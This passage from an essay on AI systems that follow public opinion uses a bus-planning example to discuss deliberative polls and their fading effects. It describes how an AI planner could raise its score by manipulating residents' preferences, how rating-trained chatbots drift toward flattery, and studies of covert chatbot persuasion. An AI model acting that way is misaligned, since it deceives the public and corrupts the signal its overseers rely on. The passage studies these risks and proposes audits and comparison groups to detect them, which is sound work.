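| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 66% | 34% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | Democrats | 83% | 59% |
| Use taxes to cut greenhouse gases | Republicans | 33% | 44% |

Some of this could have happened without any discussion, because random changes pull extreme answers towards the middle. Someone who answers 10, for example, can only move down. But random changes would have affected the control group too, and its answers hardly changed. The political direction of the shift also depended on the topic. On average, participants moved to the right on the economy and to the left in the other four areas.

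### Ten months later

*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) followed both groups through the 2020 presidential election. The researchers averaged each person's answers on the 26 polarised proposals into one score, from most liberal to most conservative. By July 2020, ten months after the weekend, participants' scores had moved most of the way back to where they started. The small difference that remained disappeared when the researchers compared it with the change in the control group.

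Their votes followed a different pattern. In October 2020, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group, which was close to the actual result.

Fishkin and colleagues explain this as a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to. They were also more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress. They had not known this any better at the end of the weekend, so they must have learned it afterwards.

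The explanation accounts for only a small part of the gap. The clearest way the weekend led to votes for Biden was by changing people's policy scores, which raised the chance of voting for him by about 2 percentage points. Even if all these extra Biden voters would otherwise have chosen Trump, the gap would widen by only 4 points, and it was 24 points wider than in the control group. The 24-point figure is also uncertain, since with samples of this size it could be off by about 10 points either way by chance.

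Participants might have been more inclined to support Biden from the start. To check, the researchers built a model that predicted the control group's votes from their earlier characteristics, including their opinions of each candidate. The model was accurate for most participants but underestimated support for Biden among those with middling policy scores. This suggests the weekend affected some votes, though the researchers cannot show how most of the effect came about.

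A later project gives some support. In 2021, 962 people deliberated online about climate policy, with a control group of 661. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, by the same research group, reports on their views a year later, just before elections to Congress. Participants who rated climate as their most important issue were about 10 per cent more likely than their counterparts in the control group to want the Democrats in control, while those who rated it unimportant were 23 per cent less likely. Crime, which they had not discussed, showed no such pattern. The deliberation seems to have strengthened the link between people's views on climate and how they wanted to vote.

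### A poll in which more of the change lasted

In another America in One Room project, on democratic reform, more than 500 people discussed American election rules online. The organisers questioned them and a control group again about three months later. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's follow-up report, *America in One Room*, gives the figures.

| Position | Before | After | Three months later | Share of the change that lasted |
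|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give people convicted of felonies the vote on release from prison | 50% | 65% | 58% | About half |
| Oppose letting parties challenge voters' eligibility at the polls | 49% | 72% | 59% | Under half |
| Use ranked-choice voting in primaries for Congress | 44% | 53% | 49% | Just over half |
| Check a random sample of ballots after each election | 57% | 64% | 64% | All |

Republicans moved further than the whole sample on the first two. Their support for letting released prisoners vote rose from 35 to 57 per cent and then fell back to 48. Their opposition to challenges at the polls rose from 31 to 63 per cent and was still 59 three months later.

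These are probably the more durable results, because the report includes only policy changes that remained significant when compared with the control group. The table does not show how many others faded completely.

The two follow-ups may be consistent. On votes for released prisoners, 8 points of a 15-point rise were left after three months. If the change kept fading at that rate, about an eighth of it, or 2 points, would be left after ten months, which is too little for a survey of 500 people to detect reliably. But the change may not fade at a steady rate, and the projects also differed in other ways. The Dallas participants lived through a presidential campaign and then a pandemic after their discussions, which covered five large subjects, while the later group discussed only one.

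### Which preference is the stable one

A city might measure 50 per cent support for a new bus network before a weekend of discussion, 65 per cent just after it and 58 per cent later. It would then have to decide which figure to act on. If stability means persistence, the first figure is the best choice, because support started there and was drifting back towards it. In Kiley and Vaisey's model of settled dispositions, the discussion could be another event that moves many answers at once and then loses its effect, like a week of breakdowns on the busiest route.

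Fishkin and colleagues reply that the reversion does not matter for consultation. People forget the arguments, go back to their usual company and news, and hear new claims from one side only. The poll's purpose was to learn what they thought while the competing arguments were fresh, and that judgement can still serve as a recommendation after their opinions have changed back.

This reply is convincing if people changed back because they forgot, but they may have learned something new. Between September 2019 and July 2020, the pandemic gave Americans new reasons to reconsider health care and the economy, and someone who changed their mind for those reasons was better informed in July than in September. Participants' votes also matched their July policy scores better than their scores at the end of the weekend, although July was closer to the election. Because the follow-ups were only surveys,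 researchers cannot use them to tell forgetting from learning. They could test this by inviting a random half of the participants back for an afternoon with the original briefing and an update on events. If those people returned to their considered view and the other half did not, forgetting would be the more likely explanation.

The reply also relies on a different kind of stability. If a second random sample went through the same process and reached the same conclusion, the considered preference would be a stable fact about the public, even though few individuals held it for long. A little evidence supports this. The 2019 participants moved to the left on the environment, and the 2021 participants changed significantly on 66 of 72 climate questions, nearly always towards doing more. But the same research group ran both projects, so a stronger test would have two independent teams write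 their own briefings and put the same question to separate samples.

Even a repeatable result may be a poor guide to some decisions. A recommendation on whether to sell a bus depot only has to be right when the city acts on it, but a network with longer walks and shorter waits has to suit people every day, including those who have forgotten why they accepted the longer walks. If the city adopted the network because of a deliberative poll and then deferred to its monthly survey, it would abandon the network as soon as opinion drifted back. The planner therefore needs a rule, set before the poll, for how long the result counts.

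Most residents would never have deliberated. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that if discussion changes participants' opinions a great deal, the people left out will disagree with the result and will not feel that it represents them. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* replies that the sample shows what those people would think under good conditions, that organisers can publicise the reasons that persuaded the participants, and that online platforms could eventually let far more people take part. The first reply does not answer the complaint, because a resident can accept the forecast of what they would think and still object to a decision based on a view they do not hold. Publicising the reasons and widening participation would help only if they reached people before the decision.

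The city can still give a considered preference a lot of weight, as long as it describes the result accurately. If most residents would say no when asked, the city can truthfully report that 65 per cent of a random sample supported the plan after a weekend of discussion, but not that residents support the plan.

### Whether groups persuade or press

People may change their answers to fit in with the group. Deliberative polls reduce this risk by keeping questionnaires confidential and not asking for a consensus, but these precautions do not remove the influence of having listened to one set of people for two days.

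*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) measured this influence in an online deliberation by 617 people connected with American colleges and universities. A language model scored each of 6,232 statements as 0 (opposing), 1 (neutral) or 2 (supportive). In groups where the average statement scored one point higher, members' opinions moved 1.6 points further towards support on the 0-to-10 scale. About 28 per cent of participants said nothing on a typical topic, and their opinions also moved, by 1.2 points.

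The relationship was stronger in groups where speakers backed up their statements, while new ideas made no detectable difference. Goyal and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people adopt well-reasoned arguments. However, their measure counted examples and anecdotes as justification, and a vivid story can persuade people without being good evidence. The deliberation also had no control group, so some people may have made up their minds from the briefing and then spoken accordingly.

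If the room does influence its members, a resident's considered preference depends partly on which room they happened to join. Random assignment helps, because rooms that lean one way tend to cancel out rooms that lean the other. But 523 people who have talked in groups of 13 no longer give 523 independent answers. Statisticians estimate how many independent answers such a sample is worth with the formula

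effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where n is the number of people, m is the size of each group and r is the correlation between the answers of people in the same group. If r were only 0.05, the 523 participants would be worth 523 / 1.6, or about 327 independent people. A planner who ignored this would be too confident in the result.

Goyal and colleagues also looked for signs that people had reconsidered their views individually. If everyone had only drifted towards the centre, their order from most to least favourable would have stayed the same. So they checked, for every pair of participants, whether the one who was more favourable before deliberating was still more favourable afterwards. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. Tau is 1 if no pairs swap, and the share that swap is (1 − tau) / 2.

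They applied it to two deliberative polls that Stanford ran with the technology company Meta. In the first, 6,342 people from 32 countries discussed how to deal with bullying and harassment in virtual-reality spaces. On a typical question, 35 per cent of pairs swapped order in the control group (tau = 0.296) and 38 per cent among participants (tau = 0.248). The difference was small, but it appeared on 69 of 71 questions in this poll and on 41 of 44 in the second, which was about generative AI. Most of the swapping happened without any discussion, as one would expect if many answers are partly random.

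Disagreement changed less predictably. In the first poll, it narrowed in the control group on all but 2 of the 71 questions, but widened among participants on 28. Discussion evidently does not push a whole sample towards one view. But the same results could occur if people conformed to others in their own room and the rooms leaned in different directions, because pairs from different rooms would swap places and the overall spread could grow. Comparing the spread of opinion within rooms to the spread between them would help to show whether this happened.

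Discussion also left fewer people without an opinion. In the first poll, the share of "no opinion" answers fell from 7.3 to 3.3 per cent among participants, but only from 9.4 to 7.6 per cent in the control group. This is one of the more useful effects for a planner worried that many residents are guessing, though some people may have formed an opinion because the setting seemed to demand one.

### Moderators, briefings and who attends

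A human moderator can steer a discussion by choosing who speaks or when to move on. In the climate project, software moderated instead. It gave each speaker up to 45 seconds, encouraged quiet members, intervened when someone was uncivil and asked the group whether it was ready for the next topic. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* reports that participants rated it at least as highly as people had rated human moderators, and that the parties moved closer together, as they had in Dallas. The Dallas result therefore probably did not depend on skilful or biased moderators. But people can be happy with a discussion that the software has biased. Because the same software runs every room, a flaw in it would affect them all, while the quirks of 40 different moderators might cancel out.

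The briefing materials give more power to the organisers, who choose the proposals, arguments and experts. A critic could suspect them of bias when nearly every change in a climate poll is towards more action. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* suggests that learning explains the changes instead. Agreement with four factual statements about climate change rose most among people who had been most opposed to climate policies. Democrats also became more supportive of new nuclear power stations, and the Dallas participants moved to the right on the economy, so the materials do not always favour one party's positions.

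None of this proves that a particular briefing was balanced. A committee can check the arguments it is given and still miss one that none of its members thought of. The bus planner could test for this by having two teams write separate briefings and randomly assigning one to each room. If the rooms reached similar conclusions, the result would not depend much on who wrote the briefing. If they reached different ones, the framing would have affected the result, and the city should treat the public as undecided.

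People who will give up a weekend to talk about policy may differ from people who will not. Fishkin and colleagues compared the Dallas participants with the control group before the event. The groups differed significantly on two of seven questions about general political knowledge, and they were almost equally willing to say that their opponents had good reasons. This makes it less likely that the organisers had gathered unusually well-informed or open-minded people. But both groups came from a standing survey panel and contained only registered voters. For a bus survey, the most serious omission would be residents who work at weekends, since many of them depend on the services under discussion. The city could pay people for their time, provide childcare and run some groups on weekdays.

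### Deliberating about rules for AI

In October 2025, Stanford researchers used the method on laws about AI. The Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes two samples, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. Participants discussed the proposals in a Colorado law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people. Topics included AI in workplaces, health care and housing, consumer rights, and the legal duties of companies that build or use such systems.

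The small samples limit what a legislator could conclude from any result. With 52 participants, a percentage could by chance be about 14 points above or below the true figure for Colorado, so 60 per cent support in the sample could mean only minority support in the state. The national figures could be off by about 7 points. Comparing the same people before and after discussion is more precise because their starting views are known, so a poll of this size is better at showing that discussion changed opinion substantially than at showing which view has majority support.

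The law was also changing. The Gazette reported that Colorado's legislators had postponed it to 30 June 2026 and that the governor had convened a working group on how to amend it. A considered preference applies to the proposal people considered. Legislators who drop a company duty that participants thought essential cannot assume that support for the old version carries over to the new one. A system that stores considered preferences should store each one with the text of the proposal and the briefing.

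AI companies have also commissioned deliberations, such as Meta's polls. Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI* describes a forum run across several companies to consult the public about AI agents. Outsiders have more reason to ask who chose the proposals when the company that pays for a poll also decides what to do with it.

### When to commission one

A deliberative poll takes months to prepare, so a city could not hold one every time its monthly figure moved. The planner should first use the quicker checks to see whether random variation, question wording or a change in policy explains the movement.

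Deliberation is worthwhile when a decision is hard to reverse and turns on facts or trade-offs unfamiliar to most people. The bus planner had signs of this unfamiliarity. More than half of the residents who wanted many routes were wrong about which streets the networks would serve, and the majority for the frequent network depended on how the question was worded. The night buses had majority support under every wording, so there was less to gain from a weekend of discussion about them.

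Suppose the city brings 400 residents together for a discussion before deciding whether to sell a depot that only the many-routes network needs. Support for the frequent network rises from 44 to 57 per cent among the participants and from 44 to 45 per cent in a control group, so the discussion added about 12 points. Six months later, support among the participants is 49 per cent.

The majority that residents reached after deliberating has since faded to an even split. The city could run the frequent network for a year and keep the depot in the meantime. Residents would then know how long the walks and waits are from experience, which would teach them better than any briefing, and a new survey would measure a view they were less likely to forget. If the city could not run a trial, the councillors would have to choose between the view people reached with the arguments in front of them and the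 one they later went back to, a choice they should have made before they saw the survey results.

### Simulated deliberation

A language model can simulate every participant in a deliberation and produce their views before and after it within minutes. Those views are a forecast of what real people would say, and the model learns nothing new about those people by making it. Real residents bring facts that nobody put in the briefing. One might know that the path to the new bus stop floods every winter, or that the hospital's night shift ends ten minutes after the last bus. A model can invent such details, but it cannot find out which are true.

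The errors are also likely to lean toward uniformity. Jenke and King's simulated respondents were more consistent than real ones, and on the website that Low and colleagues studied, opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone were more alike than those that followed a fresh interview. A simulated group might therefore converge on a question where real people would have moved further apart, as Meta's participants did on 28 of 71 questions.

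Researchers could test the forecasts by publishing the model's prediction for each question before a real deliberative poll, then comparing it with the participants' answers afterwards. The model would have to be more accurate than two simple assumptions, that nobody changes their mind and that everyone moves a little towards the centre. The polls would also have to take place after the model's training, since it might otherwise be repeating published results. A model that predicts opinions on national politics well might still do badly on a local bus network, which it has read very little about.

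Even if a simulation accurately forecast the result of a deliberative poll, it would lack part of the poll's authority because no residents would have deliberated. When 400 residents have heard the case against a plan and still support it, the council can point to people who weighed the arguments and can explain their reasons to their neighbours. The city could sensibly use a simulation before it invites the residents, to look for arguments missing from its briefing or to let moderators practise.

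## Checking whether the system changed the opinion it follows

Sometimes the system itself changes residents' minds. Suppose the bus planner also runs a chat assistant that answers questions about the proposed networks. The assistant's answers can affect the next survey, which the planner then uses to choose a network.

### How persuasion can raise a system's score

Suppose 45 per cent of residents support option X and 55 per cent support option Y. The designers score the planner by the share of residents who agree with its decision. The assistant can move 15 points of support from Y to X through its answers, but it has no similar way to move people towards Y.

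| Decision | Agreement on the first survey | Agreement on the next survey |
|---|---|---|
| Choose X and persuade people | 45% | 60% |
| Choose Y and leave opinion alone | 55% | 55% |

The planner does better with X if its score comes from the next survey, and with Y if it comes from the first. Manipulation can happen without anyone intending it, because a system that learns by trial and error will repeat the kinds of answer that tend to come before high agreement.

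The choice flips once the assistant can shift opinion by more than 10 points. If it could also shift opinion 15 points towards Y, the planner would score highest, at 70, by choosing Y and persuading more people to like it. The majority would get the network it originally wanted, but the score would still reward persuasion.

Scoring on the first survey also has a drawback. The people who switched may have misunderstood X until the assistant corrected them. The two surveys would then show the same figures as before, and a planner scored on the first one would ignore what those residents had learned.

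### Judging by initial, current or final preferences

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem formally. It starts from a Markov decision process, a standard tool with four parts: the possible states of the world, the actions the system can take, the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function that scores each step. The system looks for the way of choosing actions with the highest expected total score.

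In the standard version, the reward function never changes. Carroll and colleagues add the person's "cognitive state", written θ, which covers everything that affects how the person judges an outcome, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and an action can change θ as well as the world. In the bus example, the world is the network, the actions include the assistant's answers, and θ is what residents think. Carroll and colleagues apply the model to one person at a time but suggest it would also work for a group's combined preferences.

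The designer now has to decide which θ does the scoring. If r(θ, t) is the score that someone in state θ gives to step t, and there are H steps, the three simplest choices are

initial preferences: r(θ₀, 0) + r(θ₀, 1) + … + r(θ₀, H − 1)

current preferences: r(θ₀, 0) + r(θ₁, 1) + … + r(θ_{H−1}, H − 1)

final preferences: r(θ_H, 0) + r(θ_H, 1) + … + r(θ_H, H − 1).

In one of their examples, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob would score each showing at −100 as he is now and at 100 as a believer. Suppose leaving him alone scores 0 and there are five steps.

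| Preferences that do the scoring | Show him conspiracy theories five times | Leave him alone |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | −500 | 0 |
| Current | 300 | 0 |
| Final | 500 | 0 |

When scored by Bob's current preferences, the first showing loses 100 points and each later one gains 100, so converting him gives a positive total from the third step. When scored by his final preferences, the total is positive after a single step, because his original objection no longer counts.

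Following Bob's initial preferences protects him here only because he started as a sceptic. If he had started as a believer, the system would keep him one, and if he changed his mind, it would try to change his mind back. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking Bob again every year might not help, because if the system has kept him a believer, he will probably ask to stay one.

Judging a system by a person's initial preferences can also reward it for changing that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has a great ambition to be a poet, though being one would not make him happy. A system that follows this ambition pushes him into poetry. He then hates being a poet, but the system keeps pushing because it does not count his present misery.

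Existing systems roughly match these three cases. Recommender systems trained on clicks use current preferences. Developers often train chatbots on ratings that people give after reading a reply. This is closer to using final preferences, and it creates an incentive for flattery. A system that learns its weights once and keeps them, like one built from a single kidney survey, uses initial preferences.

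Changing how far ahead the system plans does not reliably solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases, scoring by current preferences will always reward influence over a long enough period if the changed person gives higher average scores than the unchanged one ever could. A planner that looks only one step ahead cannot plan a long campaign of influence, but it may still choose clickbait, which gets an immediate click but later loses the reader's trust.

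They also propose a stricter rule that lets the system act only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as having no system. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. In the bus case, the rule could fail in another way, by not choosing between X and Y. Both options pass if residents would prefer either one to the present network, both before and after the assistant has talked to them.

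All eight ways of scoring that Carroll and colleagues compare either allow bad influence or make the system too cautious to be much use. They also point out that the same numbers could describe piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, rather than conspiracy theories. In that case, most people would want the system to go ahead. A designer therefore needs to know how the system changed someone's mind, as well as what the person thought before and after.

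### How far a conversation can move opinion

The 15-point shift in the invented case is realistic if a chatbot spends a whole conversation trying to persuade someone. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They had 3,160 American voters use a specially built chatbot for ordinary tasks, and after four weeks randomly divided them into three groups. The first group kept the ordinary chatbot. The second group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The third group kept the ordinary chatbot for eight more weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

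The open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points in the direction the chatbot argued. Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved it by 1 point, which could have been chance. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the quiet persuasion had a detectable effect, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

One reason is that the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered it. But residents who open a transport assistant have come to talk about buses. A smaller test in the same study is closer to that situation. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, after telling it either to be balanced or to favour social media without saying so. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, enough to raise support from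 50 to about 57 per cent if opinions follow a bell curve. More than half of the effect remained three weeks later.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger set of experiments, with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. After conversations averaging nine minutes, the most persuasive standard model had moved people's agreement by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers followed up a month later with people who had talked to one of the models and found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained. The instructions and training that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

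These results suggest that a city should wait before it surveys people who have used the assistant. If 40 per cent of the 15-point shift lasted a month, support for X would then be 51 per cent, and choosing Y would again give the planner the higher score, at 55. The delay would not help if the assistant could repeat its arguments just before the survey.

### Comparing a chatbot's influence with a deliberative poll

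A city would want an assistant that sometimes changes people's minds, because some residents will have the facts wrong. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) look for a way to tell good influence from bad without first deciding which opinions are right. They take the deliberative poll as an example of fair influence and ask whether chatbots change people's opinions in a similar way.

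The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and used 65 proposals from four earlier deliberative polls, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and chatbot behaviour. Three-quarters of the participants discussed one of 12 topics with one of six language models, and the rest talked to a model about travel. Nobody told the models to persuade anyone. Participants rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation, and ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on the proposals about chatbots.

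For each proposal, the researchers compared the average shift after the conversations with the average shift in the deliberative poll. The two were positively associated for the political questions (p = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (p = 0.01). The researchers detected no association among people who had talked about travel.

The p-values indicate that the association is unlikely to be due to chance, but they do not directly measure its strength. If the roughly 30 proposals in each set were independent, the p-values would correspond to correlations of about 0.4, and the deliberative polls would account for less than a fifth of the variation in the chatbots' effects. This estimate is rough because proposals on the same topic are not independent. Random error in both sets of results also tends to make the measured association weaker than the real one.

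Two sets of opinion shifts can be positively correlated even if they go in opposite directions on every proposal. If a poll raised support for four proposals by 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and a chatbot lowered support for the same proposals by 4, 3, 2 and 1 points respectively, the shifts would have a perfect positive correlation. A designer should therefore check each proposal separately.

An assistant can move opinion in the same direction as a deliberative poll and still do so unfairly. One assistant might win people over to the frequent network by explaining the shorter waits, and another by falsely claiming there is a plan to close half the current stops. Both would pass the test if the poll had also moved people towards the frequent network. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, accept that models could move people in the right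 direction through faulty or one-sided arguments. They recommend using the benchmark alongside tests of whether people come to believe true things and whether the model represents different views fairly.

One result does suggest that the process was different. In the original polls on American politics, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points, but it barely changed after the conversations with chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the models told people what they wanted to hear, which a group of people with opposing views is less likely to do. They did not test this explanation.

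Kroner Dale and colleagues also advise developers not to train models to match the polls, because a model trained that way could simply learn to push people towards the polls' conclusions. A mismatch isn't always bad either, since a chatbot might give people a relevant fact that the poll's organisers left out. The benchmark is more useful as a warning, and they would treat a correlation of zero or below as a reason to investigate. To use it for a new bus network, the city would first have to hold its own deliberative poll.

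### Whether later approval is enough

*Constructive Alignment* proposes judging influence partly by what people think of it afterwards. In its test of reflective endorsement, a person judges everything that happened by the preferences they hold at the end. The system passes if their dissatisfaction stays below a set limit.

One objection to this test is that manipulation can produce approval. Once Bob believes the conspiracy theories, he will be glad that the system showed them to him. The test uses final preferences, the same standard that gave the system the strongest reason to convert him. Requiring a minimum level of approval is somewhat safer than maximizing approval, since the system gains nothing by raising it above the minimum. But a system that would otherwise fail can still pass by persuading people to be satisfied.

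Besides approval, *Constructive Alignment* requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind people's preferences do not grow, which would rule out most of what Bob saw. This requirement offers less protection against a one-sided assistant that says only true things. If the assistant describes the shorter waits but never mentions the longer walks, residents may know as much about the walks as before, but they will think about them less.

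*Constructive Alignment* also requires a limit on how far the system may move people's preferences from a baseline, such as what they would have been without the system. In the invented case, any limit below 5 points would stop X from overtaking Y, because each point that moves is taken from Y and added to X. If the public were split 49 to 51, the limit would have to be below 1 point, so a city should set it according to how close the decision is. The paper doesn't specify how to measure these shifts or how large they may be, and it acknowledges that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when people's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

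The city could make approval more informative by asking for it twice. Before anyone uses the assistant, the city could ask residents whether they would accept an assistant that recommends a network, or only one that answers questions. Afterwards, the city could show them what the assistant told them, let a supporter of Y reply, and ask again. If support for X fell from 60 to 48 per cent, most of the earlier change would have depended on people not hearing the reply. If support held, that would be better evidence than approval alone, though some people would stick to their new view rather than admit that a chatbot had misled them.

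### Keeping a comparison group

Carroll and colleagues define a system's influence as the difference between how a person's preferences develop with the system and how they would have developed if it had done nothing. A city can't observe the same resident both ways, but it can compare two random groups, one with the system and one without.

Suppose it gives 1,000 residents access to the assistant and asks another 1,000 to use the ordinary enquiry line, staffed by people. Support for X starts at 45 per cent in both groups. Two months later, it is 60 per cent in the first group and 48 per cent in the second. The 3-point rise in the second group may come from news or from chance. Support rose by 12 points more in the first group, which is the estimated effect of having the assistant instead of the enquiry line. With groups of this size, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4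 points.

The city should count everyone it gave access to, including people who never opened the assistant. If it counted only users, it would be comparing people who are curious about buses with everybody else. If half of the group used the assistant and the rest were unaffected, a 12-point gap for the whole group would mean a 24-point effect on users. Residents also talk to their neighbours, so some of the influence may reach the comparison group and make the gap look too small. Assigning access by district instead of by individual would reduce this problem.

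A gap shows that the assistant changed opinion, but not whether it did so fairly. Giving a third group a leaflet with the same facts would not show this either, because a conversation can persuade more than a written message with the same aim (41 to 52 per cent more, in a study by Hackenburg and colleagues). A better comparison would be a second assistant, set up by another organisation and approved by supporters of both networks. If its users moved towards X just as much, the city would have less reason to suspect the first assistant.

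The planner can also change opinion through its decisions, as when passengers buy cars after losing a route. Once the new network is running, every resident lives with it, so no comparison group remains. The city could introduce the network in a few randomly chosen districts first and survey the others before extending it to them.

### Separating the survey from the system

An outside organisation should choose the sample, the wording and the date of the survey, and keep all three from the planner until the results are in. The assistant should not interview residents itself, because it could lead them towards an answer while recording it. An independent survey can accurately measure residents' opinion without showing whether the assistant manipulated it, so the city also needs the comparison group.

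If the planner also counts petition signatures or attendance at meetings, the city should check separately whether the assistant influenced those. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that a conversation with a persuasive chatbot made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But the versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most did not reliably produce the most signatures. A survey could therefore show little change in opinion even if the assistant had persuaded many people to sign a petition.

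The city should also keep the assistant's replies, with their dates and the instructions it was following, after removing details that could identify residents. Velez and colleagues argue that hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors can find it by sending the same questions repeatedly and checking whether the answers change. For the bus assistant, auditors could send matching questions from an imaginary supporter of each network and check whether both receive the same facts.

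Auditors can automate part of this work. Hackenburg and colleagues used language models and professional fact-checkers to examine 466,769 claims from their experiments. But a fact-checker who checks claims one at a time will miss that an assistant keeps leaving out the same facts, so auditors should also count how often it mentions each advantage and drawback. Suppose the assistant mentioned shorter waits in 90 per cent of its conversations and longer walks in 20 per cent. The city could correct the assistant, tell the residents who had used it what it had left out, and survey them again before choosing a network.

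## Following the latest answer or averaging over time

Suppose the bus planner has repeated the survey, tried several fair wordings, and checked that neither a change in the service nor its own assistant explains the drop in support for the frequent network. Support is still 44 per cent, down from 54. The planner must decide how much weight to give the latest figure relative to the earlier ones.

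### The case for deferring

People have a right to decide their shared affairs even if they change their minds. An electorate can vote a government out and bring it back at the next election, and voters don't have to show that they have held their view for a year. An AI planner that waits for opinion to settle holds residents to a stricter standard than elections do.

Steingrüber and Baum distinguish authority from coercive power. Someone with authority can give commands that other people have reason to obey, while someone with coercive power can stop people from acting as they wish. AI systems seldom give commands, but they can still restrict people. If a car will not exceed a set speed, whoever chose the limit is responsible for restricting the driver. Whether such a restriction is coercive depends on the alternatives. An assistant that refuses to buy meat is not coercive if its user can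 easily shop some other way, but it may be if everyone has to shop through it.

A city has only one bus network, and a resident without a car cannot switch to a competitor. If the planner averages residents' answers over time and so keeps the frequent network for months after most of them have turned against it, whoever chose the averaging rule has imposed that network on them.

This argument shows that residents should have a say, but not that their latest answer should prevail, since either network restricts somebody. Steingrüber and Baum also point out that every democratic procedure has rules that need their own justification. "Count only the latest survey" and "average the past year" are both such rules. Someone who favors deferring to the latest survey can reply that the decision restricts people now, and that residents who have changed their minds no longer ask for the old network.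 The reply is a good one unless the public chose a slower rule. If residents had voted to average a year of surveys, a planner who followed the average would be doing as they asked.

Following the latest answer also has practical advantages. If decisions follow an average, an official who dislikes a new majority can keep saying that the average still favours the old view, and with yearly surveys this could be true for years. A rule that uses only the latest figure is also easy to check, because anyone can compare the published survey with the decision. To check an average, people also need to know where it started and how much each survey counts, and an official could have chosen either to suit a favoured result.

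### How a running average works

The simplest way to smooth a series of surveys is

new average = a × latest answer + (1 − a) × old average

where a is a number between 0 and 1. If a is 1, the system defers. If a is 0.3, the latest answer makes up 30 per cent of the average, the one before it 21 per cent, the one before that about 15 per cent, and so on. Factories use the same method to notice when a production process has drifted, a practice that *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, a set of university lecture notes, traces to 1959.

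Gallup's figures for the share of Americans who wanted less immigration show the difference between the two rules. Suppose a system restricts immigration while more than half the public wants less of it, and lifts the restriction when the share falls below half.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest answer | 41% | 55% | 30% | 29% |
| Average with a = 0.3 | 41.0% | 45.2% | 40.6% | 37.1% |

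The 2024 average is 0.3 × 55 + 0.7 × 41, or 45.2 per cent. A system that follows the latest answer imposes the restriction in 2024 and lifts it in 2025. A system that uses the average never imposes it, because the average never passes 50 per cent.

The starting figure can influence the average for years. The 2023 figure still has 34 per cent of the weight in the 2026 average, and with a = 0.1 it would have 73 per cent. Any other starting figure the system's designers chose would have kept its influence just as long.

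### What an average filters out

An average is less sensitive to chance. Let S be the variance of a single survey's random error (its typical size, squared) and V the variance of the average's. Once the average has been running for a while, V stays the same from one survey to the next, so

V = a²S + (1 − a)²V

which gives V = S × a / (2 − a). A survey of 1,000 people usually falls within about 3.1 points of the true figure. The running average usually falls within 1.3 points if a is 0.3, and within 0.7 if a is 0.1, as long as real opinion has not moved.

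The city could also reduce sampling error by surveying more people at once, but only surveys on other dates can help with events that affect everybody in the same week, such as a run of breakdowns. A similar point applies to Condorcet's jury theorem, which Steingrüber and Baum discuss as an argument for letting the public decide. The theorem holds that if a question has a right answer and each voter is more likely than not to get it right, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. It assumes that voters make their mistakes independently, but residents who have all just read the same misleading story do not. Interviewing 12,000 people over a year may therefore be a better guide than interviewing 12,000 in one week.

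Averaging also makes a well-timed campaign less rewarding. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) describes "vote sniping" in online organisations whose members vote on common rules and funds. Where voting closes at a fixed time, a member can vote in the final second and decide the result before anyone can respond. A bus company could do something similar by advertising heavily in the week before a survey. If the advertisements raised support by 10 points for that survey only, a deferring system would register all 10 points, while the average would rise by 3 points if a is 0.3 and by 1 if a is 0.1.

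However, the effect persists. With a = 0.3, the average is still 2.1 points too high at the next survey and about 1.5 at the one after, and the excess across all surveys eventually adds up to the full 10 points. Averaging spreads the campaign's influence over many surveys, which is enough to stop one burst of advertising from deciding a result, but it doesn't protect against a company that can afford to advertise all year.

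Keeping the date secret is another defence. *Dance of the DAOs* (2023) borrows a system in which members can change their votes whenever they like and the count takes place at random times that nobody knows in advance. Anyone who wanted to influence the result would have to keep campaigning. The city could likewise choose its survey dates at random and announce them only afterwards.

Some online organisations build the delay into each vote. *Hybrid-DAOs* (2024) describes conviction voting, in which members vote with tokens and a vote gains weight the longer it stays in place:

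weight = tokens × (1 − e^(−kt))

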